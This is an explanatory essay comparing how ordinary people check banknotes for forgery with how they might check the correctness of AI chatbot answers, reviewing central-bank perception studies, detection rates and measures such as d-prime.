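# Designing AI outputs whose correctness ordinary users can cheaply check

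## What it means for an answer to be cheap to check

An answer is cheap to check if the person who receives it can find out, with little time, effort, skill or equipment, whether to accept it. Central banks have worked for two centuries on making banknotes cheap to check, so that people without training or instruments can tell real notes from forgeries. The Dutch central bank's first notes, issued in 1814, had four security features, including the handwriting, according to de Heij's *Banknote design for retailers and public* (2010). Companies that build AI systems face a newer version of this problem, because their products answer questions about medicine, law and computer code for people who often cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one by reading it.

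Suppose someone sells a bicycle and the buyer hands over a 50-euro note. The European Central Bank's leaflet *The new €50 banknote* (2016) describes how to check it. The paper should feel crisp and firm, with short raised lines on the left and right edges. A portrait of Europa appears in the watermark when the note is held against the light. When the seller tilts the note, a gleam moves up and down the shiny number, which turns from emerald green to deep blue. The seller doesn't have to do all of this. Feeling the edge and tilting the number takes about five seconds, and if both checks pass, the seller has decent evidence that an official printer made the note. The strength of that evidence depends on the forgery and on whether the seller feels the note as well as looking at it.

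That evening the same person has a headache and asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult may take. The chatbot replies that the maximum is eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours, with at least four hours between doses. The person can see in five seconds that the reply is in good English, concerns the right drug and contains a number. They can't tell from the reply whether the number is right, because the sentence would look just the same if the model had written "twelve" instead of "eight".

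The reader can find the same maximum in a minute or two on *Paracetamol*, a page from the HSE, Ireland's public health service. But the HSE adds that people who weigh less than 50 kg may need a lower dose, that many cold and flu remedies already contain paracetamol, and that regular use can increase the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin. So the chatbot's reply can agree with the official maximum and still be wrong for the person who asked. That person would have to know that body weight matters before thinking to check it.

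An ordinary reader could at least have found a dose without AI. But users of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) increasingly receive arguments they could not have produced themselves, from derivations in many steps to audits of long schedules. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) start from this situation in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* and point out that users cannot tell whether to accept such an argument's claim just by reading it. The hope is that judging an answer can take less ability than producing it, as it does for some answers. Most people can confirm that a finished crossword fits its grid, even if they could not have solved it, but the paracetamol reply includes nothing similar to check it against.

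### Authenticity and correctness

An item's verification cost is the time, effort, skill and equipment a person needs to check it. The seller and the reader both want this cost to be low. The seller is checking whether the note is authentic, meaning that it comes from its claimed source, while the reader is checking whether the answer is correct, meaning that it is true or solves the problem.

Authenticity is nearly all that matters for a banknote. The central bank stands behind every genuine 50-euro note, so a seller who knows who made the note also knows what it is worth. Knowing who produced an answer is much less help in judging whether it is correct. A genuine medicine leaflet can contain a misprint, and a forged copy of the HSE's page can state the right maximum dose. A tamper-proof label could reliably show which model wrote an answer, but the reader would still not know whether the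 dose in it was right.

A reader who accepts a wrong answer from an AI system is overrelying on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. Someone who does not much trust a chatbot may still follow it to save time. The paper's definition also includes handing a task to a system when one should not, but the narrower sense, accepting a wrong answer, is the one a check could prevent. A check that made people suspicious of everything would cause a lot of underreliance, the opposite failure, in which people reject good advice.

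Ibrahim and colleagues note that answers are hard to check partly because language models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as the rest. Adding an explanation does not always help. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) counts an explanation as making an answer verifiable only if it helps the user judge whether that particular answer is correct. An explanation that makes right and wrong answers equally believable does not make them any easier to check.

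### Cheap for whom?

A pharmacist can easily check the dose that puzzles the bicycle seller, because how hard something is to check depends on the checker as well as on the item. Central banks have long sorted banknote features by who can check them and with what equipment. Reconnaissance's *Level 1, 2, 3 and 4 security features* describes the ECB's four-level scale, which the rest of the industry has adopted. Anyone can verify a level 1 feature without tools, and a part of a note or package meant to be checked this way is called a public security feature. Level 2 features require a device and are used by shops and inspectors. Level 3 features are mostly rare chemicals that only the sensors of high-speed sorting machines can identify, and level 4 features require forensic examination by central banks or the police.

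Firth and Balodis, describing the Bank of Canada's practice, grade features by how much training, time and effort people need to use them. A feature for the general public should need no training and very little time or effort. Features for cashiers can require a small amount of training, and those for bank tellers a moderate amount. Features that take specialised training and a lot of time are for law enforcement.

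De Heij says that checking a banknote should take a retailer less than two seconds and a member of the public no more than six. The retailer's limit is tighter because a retailer receives around 120 notes a day, while a private person receives one or two. At those limits, checking takes the retailer four minutes a day and the private person at most twelve seconds. By comparison, a reader of AI answers who looked up thirty claims a day at one minute each would spend half an hour.

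### Misses, false alarms and rare fakes

Two rates describe how well a person checks. The hit rate is the share of fakes or errors that the checker flags; the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine or correct items that the checker flags. Accepting a wrong answer is a miss, so every case of overreliance in the narrow sense is also a miss.

Either rate alone is misleading. A seller who refuses every note has a hit rate of 100% and no ability whatever to recognise a forgery. Van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes (2020), in *Finding counterfeited banknotes*, give the practical reasons for caring about both: central banks do not reimburse counterfeits, so a miss costs the holder money, and frequent false alarms would make cash a poor way to pay. They combine the rates into one measure of sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

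d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, larger shares give positive values and smaller ones give negative values. If a checker flags 80% of the fakes and 8% of the genuine notes, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.08) is about −1.41, so d′ is 0.84 + 1.41, or about 2.25. A person who flags notes by tossing a coin flags fakes and genuine notes at the same rate and has a d′ of 0.

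d′ measures how well a person can tell good from bad, regardless of how readily they flag something as bad. A more reluctant checker who catches only half of the fakes, but wrongly flags 1.2% of the genuine notes, also has a d′ of about 2.25. Which checker a shop should prefer depends on how much it loses by accepting a fake and by insulting a customer.

It also depends on how many fakes are about. Give the checker with 80% hits and 8% false alarms a million items:

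| | One item in 10 is bad | One item in 10,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad items | 100,000 | 100 |
| Bad items flagged | 80,000 | 80 |
| Good items flagged | 72,000 | 79,992 |
| Flagged items that are bad | about half | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Passed items that are bad | about 1 in 42 | about 1 in 46,000 |

The checker is equally skilled in both columns. A flag is a serious warning when one item in ten is bad, but it is nearly always a mistake when one in 10,000 is bad, because there are so many good items to flag wrongly.

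Euro notes are a more extreme case. *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (ECB, 2026) reports 14 counterfeits for every million genuine notes in circulation in 2025. That figure compares the fakes detected in a year with the stock of notes, so it is only a rough guide to the chance that a note handed over at a till is fake. If it were the actual chance, our checker would flag about 7,000 genuine notes for each fake.

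This is hard to reconcile with the ECB's advice, under the heading *Anti-counterfeiting*, that a note which seems fake after feeling, looking and tilting "probably is fake". For notes picked at random, that could be true only if people wrongly flagged no more than about a dozen genuine notes in a million. The advice is easier to defend for notes that someone already has reason to suspect, since fakes are more common among those. The ECB also recommends laying a suspicious note beside one known to be genuine, which is a sensible use of a flag because the holder then makes a slower and better check.

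People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Van der Horst and colleagues expect it to affect counterfeit detection too. The second column of the table is therefore optimistic, because it assumes that the checker is as good at spotting fakes when one in 10,000 is fake as when one in ten is. If the effect also applies to people reading AI answers, users of a more accurate system would have fewer errors to catch but would be less likely to catch each one.

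### Checks that hold up against a forger

A hit rate is an average over the fakes that somebody tested, and a forger can make different ones. Computer scientists therefore ask for two stronger properties: soundness, which limits how often a check passes something false, and completeness, which sets a minimum on how often it passes something true. Completeness is needed because a seller who refuses every note has a perfectly sound check, since he never accepts a fake, but he also turns away every genuine note.

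Zhang and colleagues apply both ideas to a person who questions an AI model, and allow for the person making mistakes. Their limit on false acceptances has to hold for each false claim, whatever the model replies. In one of their examples, an organiser checks a conference schedule for clashes by drawing requirements at random from a complete list and comparing them with fixed records. Because the draw decides what the organiser looks at, the model's replies cannot steer the organiser away from a clash, although a few draws from a long list may well miss it. A hologram has no comparable guarantee, because its security rests only on its having been hard to copy so far.

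### Five questions to ask of any check

The same five questions help determine how useful an easy check is, whether the item is a banknote, a medicine pack or a chatbot reply.

1. Does anything prompt the check? A feature that nobody thinks to use catches nothing. De Heij uses the term "trigger features" for properties that set off an almost unconscious check, such as the feel of the paper or a bright colour that ordinary printing inks cannot match. A wrong dose in fluent prose has no odd feel to it.

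2. Can an untrained person carry it out? This is the question of verification cost, put for the least equipped user. Tilting a note passes easily. Comparing a dose with an official page is within most people's reach, but knowing which exceptions apply may not be.

3. What does a pass prove? It may establish authenticity, correctness or something smaller than either. A reader who finds the figure of eight tablets on the HSE's page has confirmed the general maximum and has learned nothing yet about the cold remedy taken at lunch.

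4. How costly is it to fake a pass? The Bank of Canada, according to Firth and Balodis, judges how hard a note is to copy by the investment a counterfeiter needs to start, the rate at which the counterfeiter can then produce notes, and the quality of the result. Several features can multiply the difficulty. In de Heij's example, a forger has one chance in 1,000 of reproducing each of three features, and so one in a billion of reproducing them all. The multiplication is valid only if the features are independent, and a forger with good equipment may well succeed with all three. Independence is harder still to come by in text. A model that produces a confident tone can add tidy structure and technical vocabulary at almost no extra cost, so a reader who finds all three has little more evidence than a reader who finds one.

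5. What can the person do after a failure? Someone who doubts a note can refuse it and ask for another, or have a bank examine it. The timing matters, because the ECB offers no compensation to anyone who has already accepted a fake, and knowingly passing it on is a crime. A doubtful answer is likewise best caught before anyone acts on it, but refusing it achieves less. The seller who turns down a bad note still has the bicycle. The reader who turns down a bad answer still has the headache, and now needs the leaflet in the packet or a pharmacist.

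## How central banks test banknote features on the public

De Heij counted more than 50 public security features that central banks could choose from in 2010. He complained that the suppliers who develop these features know too little about the shopkeepers and customers who will use them. Several central banks try to learn more about these users by showing ordinary people real and imitation features and counting their mistakes.

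### How the main features work

Papermakers form a watermark while the sheet is still wet by making the paper thicker in some places. More light passes through the thin places, so a picture appears when the user holds the note up to a window. A copier prints on finished paper, so it can only imitate the picture with pale ink.

Raised print comes from intaglio printing, in which a press forces the paper into the inked grooves of an engraved plate. This leaves ridges of ink that users can feel by running a finger over them. An ordinary printer lays its ink almost flat. The ridges on a new note are up to about 60 micrometres high, according to van der Horst and colleagues, but they wear down with use, and wrinkles in an old note make them harder to feel.

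A holographic foil has microscopic grooves that send different colours of light in different directions, so the image changes as the user tilts the note. A scanner records the foil from one angle, so it captures only one of the images. A scanner can't capture the effect of colour-changing ink either, because the ink contains flakes made of very thin layers that reflect one colour straight on and another at an angle. In a later version, the printer uses a magnet to line up the flakes, producing the moving gleam on the current 50-euro note.

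Micro-optic features are sheets of tiny lenses over sheets of tiny images. Each lens magnifies a small part of the image beneath it, and tilting the note changes which part. The user sees a picture that slides or seems to float above the paper. A forger would have to make both layers and align them far more precisely than an office printer can.

In April 2009 the Dutch central bank graded how well forgers had copied each feature on the ten types of fake euro note it received most often. It gave 0 for no imitation, 1 for a poor one and 2 for a good one.

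| Feature | What the user does | Average quality of the imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Holds the note up to the light | 1.7 |
| Holographic foil | Tilts the note and watches the image | 1.4 |
| Raised print | Feels the surface | 0.7 |
| Colour-changing or iridescent ink | Tilts the note and watches the colour | 0.3 |

The ink may have got the best (lowest) score only because forgers saw no point in copying a feature that few people looked at. Forgers imitate only as much as they need to, and only 3% of the Dutch public knew of the ink as a security feature. De Heij also quotes German and Russian central bankers who found the ink easy to reproduce.

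### How many seconds a check can take

De Heij sets a limit of six seconds for a member of the public, which allows two seconds for each of three features. This is close to the five seconds he thinks a person can spend examining a note without being rude. These figures are partly guesswork. Dutch research had found that a whole cash payment took 19 seconds, but had not recorded what people did in that time, so de Heij divided it up himself and gave five seconds to the authenticity check.

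Some evidence suggests that de Heij was roughly right. In an ECB study of how people handle notes, participants spent an average of 3.5 seconds on the front and 1.5 on the back. In a Dutch field study that van der Horst and colleagues cite, most cashiers decided within three seconds whether to accept a note; de Heij's limit for retailers was two seconds.

Some features take longer than this to check. De Heij calculated that a transparent window would take at least nine seconds, because the user has to view it from the front, then against the light, then from the back. He expected people to look through it once, if at all.

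### The Bank of Canada's method

Firth and Balodis describe how the Bank of Canada measures both how well people judge a feature and how long they take. The bank first makes counterfeits in three grades, from crude copies, which take little money or time, to copies made slowly on specialised equipment. It then puts each note in a cardboard mask that hides everything except one feature. For a watermark, the mask has an opening on both sides so light can pass through.

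Each participant judged 300 samples in three blocks, with one grade of counterfeit in each block. One sample in five was fake, more than 4,000 times the share in circulation, which was below 0.005%. The bank chose 20% because it was the lowest share that still gave statistically useful results. It first tested students, who were easy to recruit and gave uniform data, and then a more mixed group from the general public, in case the students were unusual.

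The main result is the corrected detection rate, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Someone who flags 80% of the fakes and 8% of the genuine samples scores 72 percentage points. This measure is simpler than d′, but it depends partly on how readily people call something fake. A more cautious person who flags 50% of the fakes and 1.2% of the genuine samples has the same d′ but scores only 49 points.

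To find out whether a feature is intuitive, the bank trains one group of participants to use it and leaves another untrained. If both groups do well, the feature is suitable for the public. If both do badly, the feature is poor, and a publicity campaign is unlikely to help. If training helps a lot, the feature works but is better suited to bank tellers or the police. Radio tags on the samples record how long each judgement takes. The bank converts the effect of training and the time taken into scores from 0 to 10, then plots them against each other to match features to users.

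After testing features separately, the bank tests whole notes. It used real counterfeits from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police to test the series then in circulation, and made its own counterfeits to test new designs. The bank unveiled the design that performed best, a polymer note, in June 2011. Firth and Balodis say that the test results agreed with experience of the older notes in circulation, but they publish no detection rates for individual features, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the two agreed.

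### The Dutch study of confidence and detection

In 2016 the Dutch central bank adopted the Canadian idea of isolated features and also asked whether a feature makes people trust the note. *Perception of Public Security Features on Euro Banknotes*, by Van der Horst, de Heij and colleagues, reports 40-minute interviews with 70 members of the Dutch public.

The researchers gave 34 of these people 48 cards, one at a time, and asked them to sort the cards into genuine and counterfeit. Each card showed one of twelve features, either in its genuine version or in an imitation of low, medium or high quality. Where possible, the imitations came from counterfeits found in circulation. The rest came from a centre in Copenhagen where central banks practise forging their own notes. The researchers didn't tell participants how to check the features, because the public gets no such instructions in ordinary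 life.

The other 36 people scored 30 genuine features for confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10. These cards covered the watermark, foil, raised print, colour-changing ink and general print quality of notes from the first and second euro series. The researchers then plotted each feature's confidence score against its d′ from the sorting task, and named the four regions of the map:

| | Low d′ | High d′ |
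|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | False security | Intuitive and trusted |
| **Low confidence** | Not working | Trigger feature |

A feature in the "false security" region makes people trust a note without helping them spot a fake. That could be worse than having no feature, because people who feel reassured have less reason to look further. A "trigger feature" on this map helps people catch fakes but does little to raise their confidence.

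In both series, only the foil was both intuitive and trusted. Participants accepted just 5 of 102 imitations of the newer foil, but 14 of the 34 participants called the genuine one counterfeit. Pooled together, their answers give a hit rate of 95% (imitations caught), a false-alarm rate of 41% (genuine foils rejected) and a d′ of about 1.9. Participants may have been this strict because three-quarters of the cards were fake.

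The shiny green number on the new five-euro note did badly on both measures. The note had been in circulation since 2013, but after three years of handling it, participants still thought the genuine ink was too shiny to be real. They did better with the plainer colour-changing ink on the old 50-euro note. They also recognised the genuine raised print from the first series, but they accepted about 50 imitations of it, often because they did not know they were supposed to touch the print.

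Van der Horst and colleagues call the study qualitative. With 34 people sorting the cards, one person's answer changes a feature's false-alarm rate by about three percentage points, so the study cannot reliably rank features with similar scores. The gap between the foil and the green number is harder to attribute to chance.

### Features that explain themselves

The researchers concluded that a public feature should be "self-explaining". People should be able to see, without instruction, what to do with it and what result to expect from a genuine note. Raised print fails the first requirement because people don't know to touch it. The green number fails the second because people noticed the gleam and took it as a sign of forgery. For future notes, the researchers recommend realistic images that fit the note's theme, easy names, and a task with only one possible interpretation.

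The case for such features is that people know little about their banknotes. About 70% of the Dutch knew that euro notes have a watermark, but only 2% could say what it shows. Telling people about more features may not help much. In *Effects of awareness to security features on the confidence in banknotes* (Masuda, Pedersen and Hardeberg, 2015), 16 staff and students at a Norwegian college examined nine notes from eight countries, pointed out every security feature they could find, and then ranked the notes by how hard they seemed to counterfeit. The average number of features people found on a note accounted for 88% of the variation between notes in perceived difficulty, while the number the central banks advertised accounted for less than 1%.

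That experiment included no fakes, so it shows what makes a note look secure, not whether people can spot a counterfeit. The designs people favour may not be the hardest to copy. In 2004 and 2005 the Dutch central bank asked the public to rank hologram designs and separately ranked the same designs by how well they resisted copying. The public's favourite came last for resistance. De Heij preferred the public's second choice, which came fourth for resistance.

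### Moving images and very short glances

In an interview with Mitchell in *The Future of Banknote Security*, Jane Raymond, a psychologist at the University of Birmingham who advises central banks, argues that people remember a hologram mainly as "shiny", an effect a forger can achieve with decorative foil. The Dutch participants rejected nearly all the imitation foils, but they were studying one foil at a time and knew that their task was to find fakes. Raymond is concerned with people who glance at a note for less than a second while thinking about something else.

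Micro-optic features might suit such people better, because an image with visible depth is harder to imitate with something that only glitters. In 2020 Raymond's team tested features designed by Crane Currency, a banknote manufacturer. Mitchell reports that members of the public could spot fakes in a third of a second if the note had a 3D feature, even in dim light. Currency News (2022) gives different times for the same research. It reports that a tenth of a second was enough for the brain to produce signals that confirm authenticity, and that half a second significantly increased the rate of correct judgements. The figures may be compatible, since a brain signal comes before a decision. But neither account gives a d′, the number of participants or the quality of the fakes, so the results can't be compared with those for the Dutch foil.

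Mitchell calls the work independent, but Raymond also runs a company that tests designs for banknote firms. The University of Birmingham's summary of the effects of her research, *Enhancing the banknote security of 5 major currencies*, includes a testimonial from Crane's marketing director. These ties call for some caution but don't make the result wrong. A test by a group with no customers in the industry would be useful.

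Raymond also led a larger project, with more than 450 participants, that tested whole notes for the central banks of Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. In *Four Nations Cognitive Research*, Raymond, Dodgson and colleagues report that participants were good at detecting counterfeits after seeing a note for half a second. Several more seconds helped considerably with some currencies but hardly at all with others. The researchers explain that the brain compares each note with a stored expectation of how it should look and feel, and a mismatch produces suspicion, which leads to a closer look. If nothing seems wrong in the first half second, the person will probably accept the note without deliberately checking it.

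### Features for the next euro notes

The ECB has not published a list of security features for its next banknote series. In July 2026 the ECB (2026) unveiled ten shortlisted designs and said it expected to choose one around the end of the year. It promises new and improved features that will make the notes easier to authenticate. The technical work to turn the chosen design into a note with security features starts only after that choice, according to slides by Esselink (2025) of the ECB.

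Even so, the contest has begun to settle where the features will go and what they might show. The ECB's *Report of the Design Contest Jury on the winning design proposals* says that the bank will decide on foil stripes, watermarks and optically variable elements later, but that designers had to supply images it could turn into such features. The jury scored both the design and the position of these elements. In one shortlisted proposal, each note's foil shows a stage in a river's course and the bird that lives there. This is close to the realistic, theme-related image the Dutch researchers asked for, although the image alone will not show people that they should tilt the note.

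According to the Birmingham summary, the ECB has its own laboratories for perception tests, and central banks are reluctant to publish their design criteria. The public may therefore see the chosen features without learning how the rejected ones performed.

### From a masked feature to a shop counter

Masking a note shows participants where to look, whereas on a whole note they have to find the feature themselves. Raymond and colleagues tracked the eye movements of more than 160 people and found that participants judged notes more accurately when they looked at the main security feature within about the first half second than when they looked elsewhere, especially at the portrait. Van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes (2021) point out in *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* that the public often does not know where the features are. They tested eye-catching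 marks as a remedy, and Currency News reports that a mark worked better when it was close to the feature.

A mask also makes the task harder, because it hides the other clues that a whole note offers. The Dutch researchers say this is probably why their isolated features had lower d′ values than the 1.5 and 2.5 that other studies had found for complete notes. The two effects oppose each other, and their balance may differ from one design to the next. A good score for an isolated feature therefore justifies testing it on a whole note, as the Bank of Canada does, before deciding whether to print it.

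Participants still expect fakes when they are tested on whole notes. Van der Horst and colleagues warn that asking people whether a note is real makes them unusually distrustful. People also miss targets more often when targets are rare (the prevalence effect), so they should miss a smaller share of fakes in a test full of them than in a shop. In one visual search experiment that Van der Horst and colleagues cite, people were more than four times as likely to miss a target when 1% of the displays contained one as when half of them did.

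The tests are therefore more reliable for rejecting a feature than for predicting its success. If people cannot judge a feature in isolation, when they know that some samples are fake, they are unlikely to manage it while counting change. A high score shows that people are able to use the feature, but not whether they will use it in daily life. *Factors affecting the probability of detecting a counterfeit banknote* (van der Horst, 2022) reports that around 350,000 counterfeit euro notes are removed from circulation each year. Few are good imitations, but people had still accepted them.

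## What people check on euro notes and how many fakes they catch

Some central banks withdraw banknotes that are only slightly dirty, because they believe that people spot fakes more easily among clean notes. Replacing the notes is expensive, and the Dutch and German central banks knew of no good evidence for the belief, so in 2014 and 2015 they tested it on 250 consumers and 261 cashiers. *Does banknote quality affect counterfeit detection?* (Van der Horst, Eschelbach and colleagues, 2016) reports that clean notes helped less than expected. The experiment also measured how well people detect fakes when they are given whole notes and real counterfeits.

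### Hits and false alarms on whole notes

Each participant sorted 200 notes, half €20 and half €50, into genuine and counterfeit. Twenty were fakes that had circulated, and the researchers considered them fairly deceptive overall. The notes came in five stacks of 40, and participants knew that most notes were genuine and that every stack contained at least one fake. They had no time limit. The researchers recruited consumers in town halls, in shopping streets and at the central banks' open days. They tested the cashiers during working hours, mostly at large supermarkets.

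| | Consumers | Cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught, out of 20 | 15.8 (79%) | 17.6 (88%) |
| Genuine notes wrongly flagged, out of 180 | 14.9 (8.3%) | 8.6 (4.8%) |
| d′ calculated from these averages | about 2.2 | about 2.8 |

Consumers did well by the standards of the isolated-feature tests, but they flagged almost as many genuine notes as fakes. About a third of the notes cashiers flagged were genuine.

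Consumers took 6.3 seconds per note on average, close to de Heij's six-second limit. The fastest averaged 1.9 seconds and the slowest 17. People who took longer caught somewhat more fakes, but only up to about ten seconds per note.

Nearly all the participants spotted the fake 20-euro note made on a colour copier, but two kinds of printed 50-euro note fooled more than a fifth of them. The researchers estimate that a 25-year-old consumer would catch 89% of the fakes and a 65-year-old 72%. German consumers did better than Dutch ones, but this may be weak evidence of a difference between the two countries, because the researchers recruited most of the Germans at Bundesbank events, where people are probably unusually interested in money.

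### What people said they checked

After the test, participants listed the features they had used. More than half of the consumers named the watermark, more than half named the quality of the paper, and over four in ten named the hologram. About one in five had checked the security thread (a dark strip inside the paper), and a similar share the colours or print quality. Hardly anyone mentioned the raised print, the colour-changing number or the glossy stripe on the back.

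About 7% of consumers checked the printed signature, which is not a security feature. A forger can copy it as easily as any other flat print. It can also make a genuine note look wrong, because euro notes carry the signature of whoever was president of the ECB at the time. The test notes had three different signatures, and people who relied on this check often became very confused when they noticed. Participants aged 60 and over used the signature unusually often, although they checked most other features less than younger people did.

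These answers only roughly record what people did. Some participants wrote "tilting", which could mean the hologram or the colour-changing number. The researchers also saw people judge the paper or the printing and then leave it off their list, so the true figure for paper is probably higher.

Cashiers named the same three main features, but they used the raised print far more often than consumers did. Some retail chains in the study had taught their staff to feel for it. The earlier Dutch tests found that people often don't know to touch it without this training. In a 2021 survey that van der Horst and colleagues cite, 39% of the Dutch public could name the hologram and 2% could name the emerald number.

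### Checking more features and getting some practice

The ECB advises people to check several features, and the field study supports this. Consumers checked 2.4 features on average. Among all participants, the average hit rate rose steadily from under 80% to almost 100% as people checked more features. The likely reason is that forgers can imitate any one feature well but rarely all of them on the same note. Someone who checks only the hologram will accept a note with a good hologram and a bad watermark.

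The size of the gain is less certain because people chose how many features to check. Van der Horst and colleagues point out that those who checked four or five may have had more experience with banknotes or more interest in them. These people may also have been more suspicious in general, which would lead them to catch more fakes without being better at telling fakes from real notes.

The evidence that practice helps is stronger, because the researchers followed the same people from one stack to the next. In the sets of dirtier notes, the estimated hit rate was 19 percentage points higher in the fifth stack than in the first, with the largest improvement between the first and second stacks. False alarms fell over the same period, so people were not simply calling more notes fake. They also got faster.

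People who had checked notes in the previous six months began about ten points ahead of the others, but their lead shrank during the test. Participants learned from only 20 fakes, without seeing any scores between stacks. Having 40 notes at once probably helped, because an odd note is easier to spot when there are many others to compare it with.

*Counterfeit or genuine*, an earlier Dutch experiment by Jonker, Scholten and colleagues (2006), found a similar benefit from an educational CD-ROM made by the Dutch central bank. Members of the public caught 88% of the fakes without practice and 96% after training. Cashiers caught 98% even without training. These scores are higher than in the field study, but the conditions were easier because a third of the notes were fake and participants learned their percentage of correct answers after each of three rounds. In the first round, according to van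 der Horst and colleagues, untrained consumers caught 83%, much closer to the field study's 79%.

Because of the practice effect, the first stack is a better guide to what an ordinary person can do than the 79% average over all five stacks. By the fifth, participants had far more recent experience with counterfeits than almost anyone has in a shop. The researchers mostly agree that the first stack is the better guide, though they see an argument for the later ones, because by then people had formed an idea of how many fakes to expect.

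### Brand-new notes look suspicious

Participants wrongly flagged 14.7% of brand-new notes as counterfeit, compared with 6.5% of all genuine notes. The researchers attributed this mainly to how new notes feel, although the ECB's own leaflet says that a genuine note should feel crisp and firm. People seem to compare a note with the worn ones they usually handle, which a note in perfect condition doesn't resemble. The participants who thought the shiny green number was too shiny to be real made the same kind of mistake.

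Apart from brand-new notes, dirtier notes caused slightly more false alarms than cleaner ones. So people were least likely to mistake a genuine note for a fake if it had been in circulation for a while but was still fairly clean.

This helps explain the mixed answer to the central banks' original question. Cashiers caught 0.87 more of the 20 fakes in the clean sets than in the dirtier ones, after adjustment for age, education and other differences. But they also wrongly flagged more of the 180 genuine notes, 9.8 in the clean sets compared with 7.5 in the dirtier ones. For consumers, any difference in the number of fakes caught was too small to be reliable. Neither group was better at telling genuine notes from fakes in the clean sets. Clean notes just made people more willing to call a note fake, perhaps because small differences stand out more when no note is very dirty.

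A central bank that cares only about catching fakes could still count the cashiers' result as a benefit, but it would have to weigh that against the cost of new notes and the trouble of rejecting good ones. Training cashiers looks like a better option, since practice improved both rates.

### Sight and touch

Participants in the field study could both look at the notes and feel them, so their scores don't show whether they relied on sight or touch. Van der Horst and colleagues tested the two senses separately in experiments published in 2020.

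In the first experiment, 63 members of the public and 14 central bank experts on counterfeits looked at pictures of 60 notes on a screen, 20 of which were fake. They saw each note for half a second, for one second and for up to ten seconds. In the second experiment, 30 members of the public and ten experts handled the notes themselves. Half of the public group wore sleep masks so that they could only feel the notes. Participants handled each note once for about a second and once for up to ten seconds.

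The public's d′ scores were as follows:

| | Half a second | About one second | Up to ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight only (screen) | 0.86 | 1.05 | No reliable improvement |
| Touch only | Not tested | 0.58 | Better, but below 1.25 |
| Sight and touch | Not tested | About 1.8 | About 2.4 |

Raymond, the Birmingham psychologist, proposed the 1.25 in the table as a reasonably good score. A person who wrongly flags 8% of genuine notes, about the same as the consumers in the field study, would catch about 20% of the fakes at a d′ of 0.58, 36% at 1.05, 44% at 1.25, 65% at 1.8 and 84% at 2.4.

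People learned most of what they could from a picture in the first half second, though most thought they were guessing. Experts scored much higher than the public, but a longer look didn't help them much either. More time did help people judge notes by touch, partly because a finger has to move across a surface to feel fine roughness. In the one-second condition, participants only had time to pass the note from one hand to the other and put it down.

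The finding about sight may apply only to pictures. Tilting a picture doesn't make the ink change colour, and the researchers photographed the notes in a light that left the watermark and thread barely visible, so people had little more to find by looking longer. When people held real notes, extra time raised their d′ from about 1.8 to 2.4, and some of that gain may have come from tilting the notes or holding them up to the light.

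It is also unclear how well people can detect fakes by touch alone. Van der Horst and colleagues describe tests of Canadian notes by Klein and colleagues, in which detection rates were 87% with sight alone, 74% with touch alone and 92% with both. Raymond, however, concluded that touch is more useful than sight. She tested raised print on specially made notes, which participants first had to learn, and found that people detected even very good fakes adequately by touch. The difference may come from the notes, since her counterfeits were artificial, while the Dutch counterfeits came from real forgers and also had visible flaws, such as a poor imitation of the foil.

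People also took longer to accept a genuine note on the screen (1.9 seconds) than to reject a fake one (1.7 seconds). The researchers suggest that people search for a fault and stop when they find one, so they have to finish the search to accept a note. A feature can shorten the search on a fake by making one fault obvious, but it can't shorten the search on a genuine note as much, and nearly all notes are genuine.

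The Dutch central bank summarised this research under the title *A Counterfeit banknote can be recognised in a second* (2020). The title is fair for people who both look at and feel the note, although in one second they still miss about a third of the fakes and wrongly flag 8% of genuine notes.

### Directing attention and changing expectations

If the first glance matters so much, looking in the right place should help. In their 2021 follow-up, van der Horst and colleagues took pictures of genuine notes and replaced either the hologram or the emerald number with the same feature cut from a counterfeit. They put a bright pink frame around one of the two features. A panel of 422 Dutch adults saw each picture for one second on their own computers. The researchers told them that the frame had nothing to do with whether the note was genuine.

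People caught more fakes when the frame was around the counterfeit feature than when it was around the genuine feature on the other side. The effect was small, but it appeared again when 66 psychology students took the test without a time limit.

A real banknote couldn't use the frame in exactly this way, because its designer doesn't know which feature a forger will copy badly. The researchers propose testing frames around every important feature. This might work less well, since several bright frames would compete for attention. Forgers could also print the frames, so they would help only if people knew what to look for inside them.

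Overall performance in the follow-up was poor. On notes without a frame, the panel had a d′ of 0.39, well below the 1.05 in the one-second screen test of 2020. The task was harder because each fake differed from a genuine note in only one feature. The students, who had more time, had a d′ of 1.73, but they also differed from the panel in age and education, so it is hard to say how much the extra time helped.

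The researchers also varied how many fakes people expected by telling them, before each of three blocks, that a third, half or two-thirds of the notes would be fake. The true share was always half. When participants expected more fakes, they caught slightly more of them but also tended to flag more genuine notes. The panel's d′ did not reliably change, so the warning seems to have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling fakes from genuine notes. The students' d′ did improve when they expected more fakes, perhaps because they could respond by looking for longer.

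### Why people miss more fakes in everyday life

In all of these tests, fakes were far more common than in circulation. They made up 10% of the notes in the field study, 33% in the 2020 experiments and 50% in the follow-up. In 2025, about 444,000 counterfeits were withdrawn, or 14 per million genuine notes, according to the ECB. Just over half were €50 notes, and 27% were €20 notes. The total was 20% lower than in 2024, when the rate was 18 per million, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

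The decline appears to have continued in 2026, at least in Germany. The Bundesbank withdrew fewer fakes in the first half of the year than before (n-tv, *Weniger Falschgeld in Deutschland im Umlauf*, 2026), about 30,000 notes with a face value of €1.75 million (*Weniger Falschgeld festgestellt*, 2026). This doesn't show that people have become better at spotting fakes. NL Times (2026) attributes a similar decline in the Netherlands partly to falling cash use, stronger law enforcement and careful checking by retailers.

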